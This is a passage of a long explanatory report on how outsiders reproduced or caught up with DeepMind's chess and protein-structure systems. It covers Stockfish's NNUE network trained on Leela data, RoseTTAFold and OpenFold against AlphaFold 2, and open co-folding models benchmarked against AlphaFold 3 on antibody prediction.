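Suppose White begins a game by moving the knight from g1 to f3. In the list built around White's king, "king on e1, white knight on g1" goes off and "king on e1, white knight on f3" comes on. The other 29 features stay as they were. With invented numbers for three of the 256 units, the update is:

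| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old hidden sum | 0.40 | −0.20 | 0.90 |
| Subtract weights for the knight on g1 | −0.10 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Add weights for the knight on f3 | 0.25 | 0.15 | −0.10 |
| New hidden sum | 0.75 | −0.10 | 0.60 |

After the limiting step, the three units output 0.75, 0 and 0.60. The program corrects the list built around Black's king on e8 in the same way. Correcting both lists takes 2 × 2 × 256 = 1,024 additions and subtractions, whereas adding up all 30 features in each list would take 15,360.

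A capture removes one more feature from each list. A king move takes more computation. Lombardo (2024) explains in *Feature set analysis for chess NNUE networks* that it forces a complete refresh, because every feature in that player's list includes the king's square.

The program has to compute the later layers in full each time, but they are tiny. In Stockfish's first network they had 17,440 weights in total, compared with about 10.5 million in the first layer. Nasu also had the network calculate in small whole numbers instead of decimals, so that a modern processor could handle many numbers with a single instruction.

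This design suits alpha-beta search well. The search moves through positions that differ by a single move, so the stored sums nearly always need only a small correction. It also needs a position's score before it can decide which branches to skip, so it cannot easily wait for a graphics processor to process a large batch. Copeland reported in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* that Stockfish with NNUE examined more than 50 million positions a second, half its earlier speed but still about 500 times Leela's. In exchange for the lost speed, Stockfish got a better evaluation of each position.

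### What the network added

Hisayori Noda, a programmer from the shogi community, brought NNUE to Stockfish in 2019, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. The NNUE version remained separate and experimental until the developers merged it into the main program on 6 August 2020. In their announcement, they put the gain at more than 80 Elo, depending somewhat on hardware, and gave the two test results in the first two rows of the table. The third row shows a test of the nearly finished Stockfish 12, which a forum member posted in the thread *Why not yet a Stockfish 12 release?* (Steppenwolf, 2020).

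| Comparison | Games | Time per player | Gain in Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural against handcrafted evaluation, one thread | 60,000 | 10 seconds, plus 0.1 per move | 92.8 ± 2.1 |
| Neural against handcrafted evaluation, eight threads | 40,000 | 20 seconds, plus 0.2 per move | 89.5 ± 2.0 |
| Nearly finished Stockfish 12 against Stockfish 11 | 49,862 | not stated | 130.4 ± 1.9 |

The figure of 130 includes more than the effect of the network. The release notes for Stockfish 12, which came out on 2 September, attribute the jump to both NNUE and retuning of the whole engine. The developers also had seven months after Stockfish 11 to make other improvements.

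All three tests matched one version of Stockfish against another, and the gain looked smaller against a wider range of opponents. On an independent rating list that another member copied into the same thread, the best neural versions stood 80 to 86 points above Stockfish 11 running on one processor, with margins of error of up to 19 points. In Chess.com's 600-game tournament among three engines, Leela finished three points above an even score, Stockfish with NNUE finished even, and Stockfish 11 finished three points below. Copeland thought the three were nearly indistinguishable statistically.

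Later results were much clearer. Stockfish beat Leela 54½–45½ in the TCEC superfinal that ended in October 2020, and it has won every season since. By 2021, almost all the top engines had a version of NNUE, according to Leela Chess Zero's blog.

### Training on a rival's evaluations

The first NNUE networks for Stockfish learned to predict the scores that an engine gave to millions of positions after searching them to moderate depth. A network trained this way can be only about as good as the scores it learns from, and Leela provided better ones. Leela's network is far too slow for Stockfish's search, but speed matters much less for preparing training data, because Leela has to evaluate each position only once. Stockfish's small network can then learn to approximate those evaluations and run at full speed on an ordinary processor. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation.

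Leela's developers had made this easy by publishing the data from their training games under the Open Database License, which lets anyone use it. In Leela Chess Zero's *The importance of open data* (2021), they announced that on 14 June Stockfish had switched to a network trained on this data, and wrote that they were very pleased. For Stockfish 14, released soon afterwards, Stockfish's developers combined billions of positions evaluated by Leela with billions evaluated by Stockfish. They called the freedom to do so essential to their progress.

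Stockfish has since come to rely more on Leela. According to Lombardo, the main network for Stockfish 16.1, released in 2024, was trained first on positions that Stockfish had evaluated and in later stages on Leela's evaluations, which take more computation but are of higher quality. That version also dropped the last of the handcrafted evaluation. The developers trained networks for Stockfish 18 on more than 100 billion positions of Leela's data. For Stockfish 19 they used hundreds of billions, all rescored by a strong Leela network.

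Nobody has published a test of how much Elo Stockfish gains from training on Leela's evaluations. Stockfish 14 introduced a larger and better-designed network at the same time as the new data, so its improvement doesn't show how much each contributed. But the developers have kept using Leela's evaluations for five years, which suggests that these are better than Stockfish's own.

Leela's volunteers supply the computing power for the evaluations that Stockfish has used to beat Leela in one superfinal after another. Both projects are free, and their developers had declared a shared commitment to open data. A company that sold its engine would have had good reason to keep such data private.

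### The leading engines in 2026

Stockfish is still the strongest chess engine. In the TCEC season that ran from January to April 2026, it won its twelfth title in a row, beating a newcomer called Reckless 59–41 (Chessdom, *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*). Leela had lost the previous superfinal 42½–57½ and did not qualify for this one, but it scored 50% against Stockfish over a small number of games in the 2026 Premier Division, according to a post in the forum thread *TCEC S29 Superfinal* (2026). Stockfish 19 followed in September and was up to 44 Elo stronger than its predecessor.

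The margins in these matches are not comparable with AlphaZero's 64–36. Top engines now draw so often from normal positions that the organizers start games from openings that strongly favor one side, and each engine plays both sides in turn, according to the African Chess Confederation's report on an earlier superfinal. The 2026 superfinal had 64 decisive games out of 100, compared with 19 in the February 2019 superfinal. A different choice of openings could have widened or narrowed Stockfish's 18-point margin.

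AlphaZero has never entered a public tournament, so its place in this ranking has to be inferred. Stockfish has almost certainly overtaken the 2017 version of AlphaZero. Stockfish's developers measured version 14, from 2021, at 400 Elo or more above Stockfish 7, a top engine of 2016, and they have added several large gains since. Stockfish also regularly beats Leela, which uses AlphaZero's method and has had years of further training. DeepMind may have had a stronger version of AlphaZero in private, since ChessBase reported in 2018 that Demis Hassabis had spoken of one.

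### How much Stockfish owed to AlphaZero

Stockfish's developers may have added a neural network because they saw AlphaZero win with one. Lombardo comes close to this view, crediting AlphaZero with a paradigm change that altered the course of all modern engines. The dates are consistent with this explanation, since Nasu's paper appeared less than five months after DeepMind's.

In Nasu's own account, DeepMind played a smaller part. He cites both AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and writes that the success of large networks in Go had led shogi programmers to try them. His source for this is the AlphaGo paper of January 2016, which came out almost two years before AlphaZero. He also says his network's structure differs greatly from AlphaZero's. It has no convolutional layers, outputs no move probabilities, and works with alpha-beta search instead of AlphaZero's tree search.

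The most important part of the design came from shogi, where programmers had for years been correcting their evaluation sums after each move. The method had spread widely after the source code of a program called Bonanza was released in 2009. Nasu describes his update rule as the same calculation applied to a list of numbers instead of a single one. An earlier shogi program had also used a nonlinear evaluation, adjusting the value of each piece according to the safety of the two kings. Nasu planned to train his network with methods like those shogi programmers already used for their weighted sums, without AlphaZero's self-play loop.

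DeepMind's work probably encouraged Nasu to try a neural network, but he needed none of its technical details. AlphaZero contributed even less to Stockfish's recovery before August 2020, which came from conventional improvements. AlphaZero and Leela may have motivated the volunteers, but there is no good way to measure that.

AlphaZero's influence on Stockfish is much clearer from 2021 onward. Leela's developers built their engine from DeepMind's papers, and Stockfish's networks are trained on Leela's evaluations. AlphaZero's method has therefore contributed to Stockfish's present strength, although Stockfish's developers never had to run it themselves.

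If DeepMind had published only the match result, Leela would have taken longer to appear and Stockfish would probably be weaker today. But conventional development and NNUE would probably still have brought Stockfish to AlphaZero's 2017 level by late 2020. Keeping the method secret could have protected DeepMind's lead in chess for about three years at most.

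## Reconstructing AlphaFold 2 before and after publication

The groups that rebuilt DeepMind's game programs all started from a published paper. Outsiders copied AlphaFold 2 twice, once before DeepMind published its full paper and once after. David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington worked from a conference talk and a three-page abstract, and in about six and a half months it produced RoseTTAFold, which came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy. The OpenFold project later started from DeepMind's full paper, code and trained weights, and matched AlphaFold 2's accuracy.

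### What DeepMind showed at CASP14

DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in CASP14, the 2020 round of the blind contest, which ran from May to July. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that AlphaFold 2's median error in the position of a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method. In CASP's overall ranking, AlphaFold 2 scored 244.0 and Baker's group came second with 92.1, according to the review *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*. Mohammed AlQuraishi, who later helped lead OpenFold, wrote in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* that DeepMind's 2018 entry had stayed within the usual expectations of academic progress, but that this result was very different.

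DeepMind announced the result on 30 November 2020 and gave a brief presentation the next day. It promised a detailed paper and access to the software but revealed little else, according to *Deep Mind's AI for Protein Structure Is Coming to the Masses*, Portside's repost of Ewen Callaway's July 2021 report for *Nature*. The announcement, as quoted by 9to5Google (2020), described the network in a few sentences, and DeepMind also published a diagram. *AlphaFold 2 is here* (2021) says that this diagram was the best guide available until the following July, and that even deep learning experts could only make educated guesses about the details.

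Baker's team learned more from the conference itself. *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a three-track neural network* (Baek, DiMaio and colleagues, 2021) lists five features of AlphaFold 2 that DeepMind described there. One was that AlphaFold 2 started from the aligned sequences of related proteins from many organisms, whereas earlier programs reduced these sequences to a table of statistics before passing them to the network. The sequences contain clues about which parts of the chain touch in the folded protein, because when two amino acids are in contact, a mutation in one often goes with a mutation in the other.

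DeepMind had also replaced convolutional layers, which combine information from neighboring points, with attention, which lets any part of the chain draw directly on any other part. The network had two tracks, one for the sequences and one for a map of the distances between amino acids, and passed information back and forth between them. Another component then adjusted the atoms' coordinates directly. It was equivariant, meaning rotating its input structure rotated its output in the same way. DeepMind trained the system end to end, so errors in the final coordinates led to corrections in every layer.

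These hints told Baker's team what kinds of components to use, but not how to connect them.

### Building RoseTTAFold from five hints

Minkyung Baek, the computational chemist who led the project, told Chemistry World that the work was like trying to copy a great painting after only hearing about it. Her team tried many ways of passing information between the parts of a network. The first version that worked had two tracks, like AlphaFold 2, and was considerably more accurate than trRosetta, the program that earned the laboratory second place at CASP14.

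The team then added a third track to create RoseTTAFold. One track carries the aligned sequences, another carries estimated distances between each pair of amino acids, and the third carries three-dimensional coordinates for the backbone. The tracks repeatedly update one another. If the sequences suggest that the 20th and 90th amino acids in a chain touch, the distance track gives that pair a short distance, and the structure track moves them together. This may also bring the 25th and 85th close to each other. That information passes back to the distance track and can change how the network interprets the sequences.

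The team's graphics processors had too little memory to train on large proteins whole, so the team trained the network on pairs of segments from different parts of a chain, totaling 260 amino acids per pair. To predict a new structure, the program processes many such pairs and averages the results. One version of RoseTTAFold then passes the predicted distances and orientations to PyRosetta, an existing modeling program, which builds a structure with all its atoms. In the other version, the network produces backbone coordinates directly.

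Baker's team posted a preprint in mid-June 2021 and opened a public server. Researchers submitted more than 4,500 proteins to it in about a month, according to the Institute for Protein Design (2021), which Baker directs. The project had wealthy supporters, including Microsoft, which contributed money, expertise and cloud computing time.

### How close RoseTTAFold came

Baek and colleagues compared the programs on the CASP14 proteins by their average TM-score, a measure of how closely two structures match overall. AlphaFold 2 scored highest, followed by the PyRosetta version of RoseTTAFold and then the end-to-end version. Both versions clearly outperformed the team's two-track network and its CASP14 entry, which had placed second. RoseTTAFold had therefore closed part of the gap between AlphaFold 2 and everyone else.

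That comparison was not blind, because the team built RoseTTAFold after CASP14 had ended. The team also entered CAMEO, a continuous test in which servers predict structures that experimenters have just submitted to the public archive. On 69 medium and hard proteins between 15 May and 19 June 2021, RoseTTAFold outperformed every other server. AlphaFold 2 was not yet public, so this result is evidence that RoseTTAFold was better than older methods, but not that it came close to AlphaFold 2.

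RoseTTAFold was accurate enough for some purposes. Crystallographers often need a good predicted structure before they can interpret their X-ray data. Baek and colleagues took four data sets on which earlier attempts had failed and solved all four with RoseTTAFold's predictions. Predictions from trRosetta solved none of them. RoseTTAFold could also predict how several proteins fit together, although the team had trained it only on single proteins. GeekWire noted that DeepMind had so far run its program only on single proteins.

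RoseTTAFold needed much less computing power per prediction than AlphaFold 2 had used at CASP14. DeepMind had reported using several GPUs for days on a single protein. RoseTTAFold first searched for related sequences, which took about an hour and a half. The end-to-end version then took about ten minutes on one RTX 2080, a gaming GPU, for a protein of fewer than 400 amino acids. The more accurate PyRosetta version took five minutes on the GPU and another hour on 15 CPU cores.

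This advantage ended when DeepMind released AlphaFold 2. John Jumper, who led the AlphaFold team, told *Nature* that the public version was about 16 times faster than the one used at CASP14. According to his team's paper, each of AlphaFold 2's five networks took about a minute on a V100 to process a protein of 384 amino acids.

Baek and colleagues gave several possible reasons for the remaining difference in accuracy: their hardware had limited the size of their networks, DeepMind might have had a better architecture or training objective, and AlphaFold 2 had used far more computation per prediction. The extra computation probably explains little of the difference. At CASP14, DeepMind had run the main part of each network several times with different random selections of sequences, which is called ensembling. Jumper and colleagues later found that leaving out ensembling made the program eight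 times faster and barely changed its accuracy.

A shortage of engineering skill is a more plausible reason. Baek told *Nature* that her laboratory had no deep-learning engineers. Jinbo Xu, a computational biologist at the University of Chicago who worked on neither program, suspected that DeepMind owed its success to engineering expertise and greater computing power.

### Whether RoseTTAFold hastened DeepMind's release

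Both papers appeared on 15 July 2021, RoseTTAFold's in *Science* and AlphaFold 2's in *Nature*. DeepMind made its code public the same day. Baker's team had released its program a month earlier, which could suggest that competition forced DeepMind to publish.

The dates make this unlikely. *Nature* received Jumper and colleagues' paper on 11 May, four weeks before *Science* received the paper from Baker's team and five weeks before the RoseTTAFold preprint. DeepMind had also promised at CASP14 to publish its method and share the software. Demis Hassabis told Fortune (2021) that the July release was the first step toward keeping that promise.

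RoseTTAFold preceded DeepMind's release and could still have brought it forward, but only slightly. *Nature* published DeepMind's paper just three days after accepting it, possibly because of RoseTTAFold, and a free alternative may have made a prompt release of the code more attractive. There is no direct evidence of either effect, though, and no hint of one in Callaway's report, which quotes members of both teams.

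DeepMind thus ended its own exclusive lead at AlphaFold 2's level of accuracy seven and a half months after announcing the result and about a year after the program made its CASP14 predictions. RoseTTAFold, which was somewhat less accurate, had ended the lead at its own level a month earlier.

### What the paper and the release added

The *Nature* paper described several design features that were not on Baek and colleagues' list of five. One was a way of keeping the distance map consistent. If one amino acid is 5 ångströms from a second, and the second is 6 ångströms from a third, the first and third cannot be more than 11 ångströms apart. In each of its 48 successive blocks of layers, AlphaFold 2 updates its information about every pair of amino acids by using the other two sides of the triangles the pair forms with other amino acids.

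AlphaFold 2 also feeds its outputs back into the network several times, which DeepMind called recycling. Baek and colleagues had thought that AlphaFold 2 processed coordinates only after it had finished processing sequences and distances. That was true within a single pass, but recycling let the predicted structure from one pass influence the next. AlphaFold 2 could therefore get some of the benefit of RoseTTAFold's third track without having one.

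DeepMind had also generated extra training data. It trained a first network, used it to predict structures for about 350,000 sequences, and kept the high-confidence predictions. It then trained a new network from scratch, drawing 75% of the examples from these predictions and 25% from experimental structures. Jumper and colleagues reported that this self-distillation considerably improved accuracy.

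Reconstructing AlphaFold 2 required no proprietary data. The experimental structures came from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, and the sequences came from databases that were already public or that DeepMind and its collaborators released. Training a network took 128 cores of Google's TPU v3 chips for about 11 days, far less hardware than the 5,000 chips that generated AlphaZero's games.

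Outsiders got the code and the trained weights along with the paper. They could therefore run DeepMind's trained network, although Fortune reported that they would still have to train it themselves. A week later, on 22 July, DeepMind and the European Molecular Biology Laboratory published 350,000 predicted structures, including those of all 20,000 or so human proteins, according to Chemistry World. By July 2022 the predictions covered nearly every catalogued protein, according to a later note on DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020). A biologist interested in a known protein could usually look up its predicted structure without running any program.

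### OpenFold: training the published design again

DeepMind's release let anyone run AlphaFold 2, but outsiders could not readily train it. Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024) explain in *OpenFold* that DeepMind had left out the training code and the sequence alignments used as training data, which take a great deal of computation to produce. Without these, other researchers could not easily study how the network learned or adapt it to new tasks. DeepMind could do both, and it retrained AlphaFold 2 on groups of proteins bound together to produce AlphaFold-Multimer, then the best program for predicting the structures of such groups. Publishing the weights ended DeepMind's exclusive lead in predicting the structures of single proteins, but the company kept an advantage in building successors.

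The OpenFold team rewrote AlphaFold 2 in PyTorch, the most widely used deep learning framework, and kept the network's calculations identical, so each program can run the other's weights. Unlike anyone rebuilding AlphaZero, the team could check its code by running the original weights in it and comparing the predictions with AlphaFold 2's.

The team replaced the missing data with OpenProteinSet, an open reproduction of AlphaFold 2's training set. They selected about 270,000 of its roughly 15 million alignments, choosing ones that were varied and contained many related sequences. DeepMind had started from the same database but ended up with 355,993. Ahdritz and colleagues suspect that the numbers differ because DeepMind's paper describes one filtering step ambiguously.

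The team used AlphaFold 2 to predict structures for these alignments, then added about 132,000 distinct experimental structures from the Protein Data Bank. OpenFold is therefore partly a distillation of AlphaFold 2, and its success doesn't prove that the paper alone would have been enough. A team without the weights could have followed DeepMind's procedure and trained a preliminary network to make the predictions, but this would have required another training run.

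Ahdritz and colleagues compared the two programs on nearly 200 recent proteins from CAMEO, using lDDT-Cα, a score from 0 to 1 that measures how well a prediction reproduces the distances between nearby amino acids. The programs' scores agreed very closely from protein to protein. The team later tested OpenFold on proteins from CASP15, the 2022 contest, and again found the two programs about equally accurate.

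OpenFold was still training during much of CASP15, so it lagged AlphaFold 2 by at least a year and a half counted from DeepMind's announcement, or roughly a year counted from the paper. RoseTTAFold took much less time but performed less well. By the time OpenFold matched AlphaFold 2, anyone who only wanted accurate predictions had been able to run AlphaFold 2 itself for about a year.

The copy also made predictions three to five times faster than AlphaFold 2 for most proteins. On a single GPU, it could handle chains and complexes of more than 4,000 amino acids, while AlphaFold 2 ran out of memory beyond 2,500.

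### Training on much less data

Once they could train the network, Ahdritz and colleagues tested how much data it needed by training new versions on random samples of the experimental structures, without any of AlphaFold 2's predictions. With all the experimental data, the network peaked at an lDDT-Cα of 0.83 after 20,000 training steps. With only 10,000 protein chains, 7.6% of the total, it passed 0.81 within 7,000 steps. With 1,000 chains, it reached 0.64. The first AlphaFold, which DeepMind had trained on more than 100,000 chains, had a median of 0.62 at CASP13 in 2018, although on a different set of proteins.

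A random sample still contains most of the common kinds of protein, so the team also removed whole categories, using CATH, which groups proteins by shape. CATH's broadest groups, called "classes", differ in how much of the protein chain forms α-helices (coils) and β-sheets (strands lying side by side). A "topology" is a much narrower group of proteins with the same overall fold. The team set aside 100 topologies for testing and trained on different shares of the rest. The table gives each network's average score on the CAMEO proteins.

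| Training data | Average lDDT-Cα |
|---|---|
| All remaining topologies | 0.806 |
| Half of them | 0.786 |
| 10% of them | 0.678 |
| 5% of them | 0.567 |
| Only proteins made mainly of α-helices | 0.689 |
| Only proteins made mainly of β-sheets | 0.713 |

Reducing the variety of the training data hurt performance more than reducing its quantity. A network trained on 10% of the topologies, about 6,400 chains, did worse than one trained on 5,000 random chains. Yet even networks trained on almost no β-sheets, or almost no α-helices, made usable predictions for many proteins containing both. Ahdritz and colleagues concluded that the network learns mostly from local patterns and depends less on whether a protein's overall shape appeared in its training data.

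These results suggest that rivals mainly lacked AlphaFold 2's design. A rival that had known the design in 2020 could have beaten the previous generation of programs with less than 1% of the experimental structures, all of which were public.

The experiments have two important limits. Networks that were trained briefly on small samples had not learned the rarer structural features or the finer physical detail that the full model captures. They also received alignments of related sequences, which contain a lot of information about structure. When Jumper and colleagues removed two of the large sequence databases from AlphaFold 2's inputs, its average score on the CASP14 proteins fell by 6.1 GDT points. Removing only one of them lowered the score by less than a point.

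### Making training cheaper

OpenFold's main training run took about 50,000 GPU-hours on 44 A100 GPUs, or 47 days if every GPU ran throughout. This is 5.7 GPU-years, compared with 74 for Facebook's Go program, though the A100 is newer and faster than the V100s Facebook used. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, the run would cost about $100,000.

Most of that time went into small improvements. OpenFold reached about 90% of its final accuracy after 1,500 GPU-hours and about 95% after 2,500, which would cost $3,000 and $5,000 at the same price. A laboratory could therefore test a new variant of the design for a few percent of the cost of a full run, which made the experiments on smaller data sets affordable.

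Following DeepMind's published procedure did not always work. In some runs accuracy stayed very low for thousands of steps, and the team never established whether the cause was a mistake in its own code or a property of AlphaFold 2. It did find a remedy, which involved AlphaFold 2's main training objective. This objective takes the viewpoint of each amino acid *k* in turn and compares the predicted position **x**_ki of every atom *i* with its true position **y**_ki:

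loss = average over all *k* and *i* of min(‖**x**_ki − **y**_ki‖, *d*)

The cap *d* stops a few very bad errors from dominating the loss. Early in training, however, nearly every error is larger than *d*, so the loss stays the same when a prediction improves slightly, and the network gets no indication of which way to change. In 90% of training batches, DeepMind had applied the cap to all the proteins at once, so the network learned very little from most batches at this stage.

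The OpenFold team instead applied the cap to about 90% of the proteins within each batch. In a batch of 132, about 13 proteins would then be uncapped and still provide a useful signal. Of five runs with the original procedure, two learned quickly, two learned late and one failed to learn. All 15 runs with the new procedure learned quickly. The change also sped up convergence to high accuracy by about 30% without affecting the final result.

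The team added a lower-precision mode that let researchers train the model on older GPUs such as the V100. FastFold, a community project, later made further substantial improvements, including faster training by splitting a single model across several GPUs.

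## Copying AlphaFold 3 and IsoDDE when code or method was withheld

DeepMind released AlphaFold 2's method, code and trained weights on the same day, but it withheld much more of AlphaFold 3 in 2024. In 2026 Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company spun out of DeepMind, announced a stronger system called IsoDDE and published only its test results. Outsiders had working imitations of AlphaFold 3 within four months but took about two years to match it at predicting how antibodies bind to their targets. An open program came close to IsoDDE on part of that task in less than five months but remained far behind it on drug molecules.

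### What DeepMind released of AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 3 does co-folding, the prediction of the joint shape of several molecules bound together, which can include proteins, DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (Jang, Kim and Ahn, 2026) describes the two-stage design that AlphaFold 3 shares with its imitators. A large network, the trunk, builds a table with an entry for every pair of units in the complex, where a unit is typically an amino acid or a single atom of a drug. Each entry encodes how the two units relate in space. A smaller network then starts from random atom positions and uses the table to remove the noise step by step until it arrives at a structure. Different random starts, called seeds, can lead to different structures, so users generate many and keep the one with the highest confidence score from the program.

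DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs published AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* in May 2024. The paper described the method in detail but came without code. Researchers could use the program only through a free web server, which limited daily jobs, accepted only a short list of small molecules and barred commercial use. In November 2024 DeepMind released the code for running AlphaFold 3 and began giving the weights to academics who applied. The terms still barred commercial use and also forbade training a similar program on AlphaFold 3's predictions.

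Because of that last condition, rivals were not allowed to train on AlphaFold 3's output the way OpenFold had trained partly on AlphaFold 2's. But AlphaFold 2 was still available. The OpenFold3 Team's *OpenFold3-preview2 Technical Report* describes a training set of predicted structures for about 13 million protein sequences, which the team made by running OpenFold with AlphaFold 2's weights. DeepMind's earlier openness therefore made its later restrictions less effective.

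### Early copies and where they trailed

The first copies came from the Chinese company Baidu, the American start-up Chai Discovery and a small group at MIT, which built Boltz-1 in four months. All three worked mainly from the AlphaFold 3 paper, because DeepMind released its code only about a week before Boltz-1 appeared. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, followed with Protenix. OpenFold3, from a consortium led by Mohammed AlQuraishi at Columbia University, launched on 28 October 2025, according to Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*.

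| Copy | Date | Months after AlphaFold 3 | What its developers opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelixFold3 (Baidu) | August 2024 | 4 | Code and weights, for non-commercial use |
| Chai-1 | September 2024 | 4 | Weights and code for running it |
| Boltz-1 (MIT) | November 2024 | 6 | Weights, training code and data, with commercial use allowed |
| Protenix (ByteDance) | January 2025 | 8 | Weights and code, with commercial use allowed |
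| OpenFold3-preview | October 2025 | 18 | Weights and code; training data to follow |
| OpenFold3-preview2 | Early 2026 | about 22 | Weights, training code and all training data |

These programs did the same job as AlphaFold 3, but most were noticeably worse at predictions involving antibodies. An antibody is an immune-system protein that grips a target, called an antigen, with a few flexible loops. An antibody and its antigen have not evolved together, so a program cannot rely on linked mutations to tell which parts touch. The loops that make contact are also the most variable part of the antibody. Predicting how antibodies bind is commercially valuable because antibody drugs bring in tens of billions of pounds a year.

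Researchers score these predictions with DockQ, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well a predicted interface between two molecules reproduces the real one. A score of at least 0.23 counts as acceptable, 0.49 as medium quality and 0.80 as high quality. The success rates below are the share of interfaces with an acceptable prediction, unless the text gives a stricter threshold.

AlphaFold 3 was itself far from reliable on antibodies. *What has AlphaFold3 learned about antibody and nanobody docking* puts its high-accuracy success rate at 8.9% for antibodies and 13.4% for nanobodies, which are small single-chain antibodies. In *Evaluating Deep Learning Based Structure Prediction Methods on Antibody-Antigen Complexes*, a benchmark from Arne Elofsson's laboratory, AlphaFold 3 beat AlphaFold 2, Boltz-1 and Chai-1, but its accuracy fell sharply on complexes unlike any in its training data.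 The researchers concluded that it had mainly learned to recognize distant structural similarities and had learned little about the physics of binding.

The early copies did much worse than AlphaFold 3. *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* (Hua, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested several of them on its 2026ARK-AB set of 164 recently solved antibody–antigen complexes. Chai-1 succeeded on 16.7%, the first OpenFold3 preview on 21.9% and Boltz-1 on 25.0%. Jang and colleagues ran AlphaFold 3 on nearly the same set, and it succeeded on 47.7%. Neurosnap's *OpenFold3*, which summarizes the first preview's results, also reports that the preview trailed AlphaFold 3 most on antibody–antigen complexes. The 2026ARK-AB comparison did not include HelixFold3 or the original Protenix, but Apheris' *Co-Folding AI* reports that both trailed Protenix-v1, ByteDance's next version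 of Protenix, on antibody, protein and drug-molecule tests.

Some of the shortfall came from ordinary programming mistakes. The OpenFold3 Team found several in its first preview, including one that multiplied two chains' identification numbers instead of checking whether they were the same. The first OpenFold team had checked its code against DeepMind's weights, but AlphaFold 3's license probably barred a project with corporate members such as Novo Nordisk from doing so. The team even had to get AlphaFold 3's predictions from an academic collaborator to compare them with the finished program's.

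In February 2026 Protenix-v1 became the first of these copies to reach AlphaFold 3's level on a standard antibody test. According to Apheris' summary of ByteDance's figures, it succeeded on 52.3% of interfaces, against 48.8% for AlphaFold 3, but those figures came from a modest number of seeds. The OpenFold3 Team compared the programs on DeepMind's own antibody test set with up to 1,000 seeds each, and AlphaFold 3 gained more from the extra attempts than either Protenix-v1 or OpenFold3-preview2. AlphaFold 3 also remained the best overall on Runs N' Poses, which tests how well programs place drug-like molecules in proteins. The team concluded that no copy had yet matched AlphaFold 3 on every type of molecule. In March 2026 the OpenFold Consortium's announcement on Business Wire still listed better antibody–antigen prediction among its main goals for the year.

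### The open programs that passed AlphaFold 3

Three open programs released between April and July 2026 had higher reported scores than AlphaFold 3 on antibodies. ByteDance released Protenix-v2 in April. In June, the research organization Biohub released ESMFold2, which adds information from a language model trained on protein sequences. Aureka AI Research released OpenDDE in July. Biohub and Aureka each published tests in which their own program led.

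Tamarind Bio's *The Open Models that Outperform AlphaFold3* reports that many developers had claimed parity with AlphaFold 3 over the previous year, but that a substantial share of their models did worse than advertised when others tested them. Tamarind therefore ran the three new programs itself and concluded that their results were real. But Tamarind sells access to all three, and it took AlphaFold 3's scores from earlier publications instead of running the program alongside them.

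Jang and colleagues at KAIST, a Korean university, made a better-controlled comparison. They ran AlphaFold 3 and the open programs on the same sequence alignments, generated 25 structures per complex with each program, and kept the one with the highest confidence score. They did not test Protenix-v2, so their rows in the table show Protenix-v1. FoldBench is a public benchmark covering many kinds of complex, and the Elofsson set is the academic benchmark described above.

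| Test and tester | Interfaces | AlphaFold 3 | Protenix | ESMFold2 | OpenDDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FoldBench, Tamarind Bio | 172 | 47.9% (published) | 67.1% (v2) | 71.1% | 76.1% |
| FoldBench, Hua and colleagues | not stated | 48.8% | 48.5% (v1) | 58.1% | 70.0% |
| FoldBench, Jang and colleagues | 170 | 52.4% | 47.6% (v1) | 52.4% | 59.4% |
| Elofsson set, Tamarind Bio | not stated | 60.9% (published) | 58.2% (v2) | 65.5% | 64.5% |
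| 2026ARK-AB, Jang and colleagues | 398 | 47.7% | 45.9% (v1) | 48.7% | 58.9% |

OpenDDE beat AlphaFold 3 in every row, so its advantage on antibodies is fairly certain, but the size of that advantage is not clear. On FoldBench, it ranges from 7 points (12 interfaces) in the KAIST test to 28 points in Tamarind's.

The number of seeds explains some of this spread. Hua and colleagues found that OpenDDE's FoldBench score rose from about 62% with one seed to about 73% with a very large number, and Tamarind did not state how many it used. But Jang and colleagues measured only 59.4% with five seeds, which is lower than Hua and colleagues' score with one, so other parts of the setup, such as the sequence alignments, must matter too. ESMFold2's score varies even more, from 52.4% to 71.1% on almost the same interfaces. A developer that compares its own well-tuned runs with someone else's published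 figure for AlphaFold 3 could easily report a large gain that comes mostly from the setup.

The KAIST results support only rough parity between ESMFold2 and AlphaFold 3 on antibodies. The evidence for Protenix-v2 is weaker. Protenix-v2 scored below AlphaFold 3 on the Elofsson set, which Tamarind considers the fairer test because its complexes were published after September 2021, when the programs' training data ends. AlphaFold 3's published score is higher on this supposedly harder set than on FoldBench, which suggests that the two figures came from different setups. No one has yet published a test in which the same team ran Protenix-v2 and AlphaFold 3 under matching conditions and checked the structures.

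None of the new programs is better than AlphaFold 3 at everything. In the KAIST tests, OpenDDE placed 55.3% of FoldBench's drug-like molecules correctly, compared with 61.2% for AlphaFold 3 and 64.3% for ESMFold2. AlphaFold 3 still beat all three open programs in overall shape accuracy on 18 large protein assemblies from the 2024 CASP contest.

Outsiders can also combine the programs, since the weights are available. Jang and colleagues did this without retraining the original programs. They trained small networks to translate one program's table of pair relations into another's format, averaged the tables from AlphaFold 3, Protenix-v1, ESMFold2 and OpenDDE, and had one of the open programs generate structures from the result. With OpenDDE generating the structures, the FoldBench antibody score rose from 59.4% to 68.2%. Developers could not easily prevent such uses by withdrawing a release.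 For example, *Protenij*, an independent project, already distributes its own converted copies of ByteDance's weights, including those of Protenix-v2.

AlphaFold 3 thus kept its lead over open programs on antibodies for 21 months after publication, going by ByteDance's own figures for Protenix-v1, or 26 months, going by the first academic test in which an open program clearly beat it. By comparison, OpenFold took about a year to match AlphaFold 2 after DeepMind had published everything except the training code and data. Secrecy doesn't fully explain the difference, because AlphaFold 3 also covers many more kinds of molecule and needs more training.

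### IsoDDE: test results without a method

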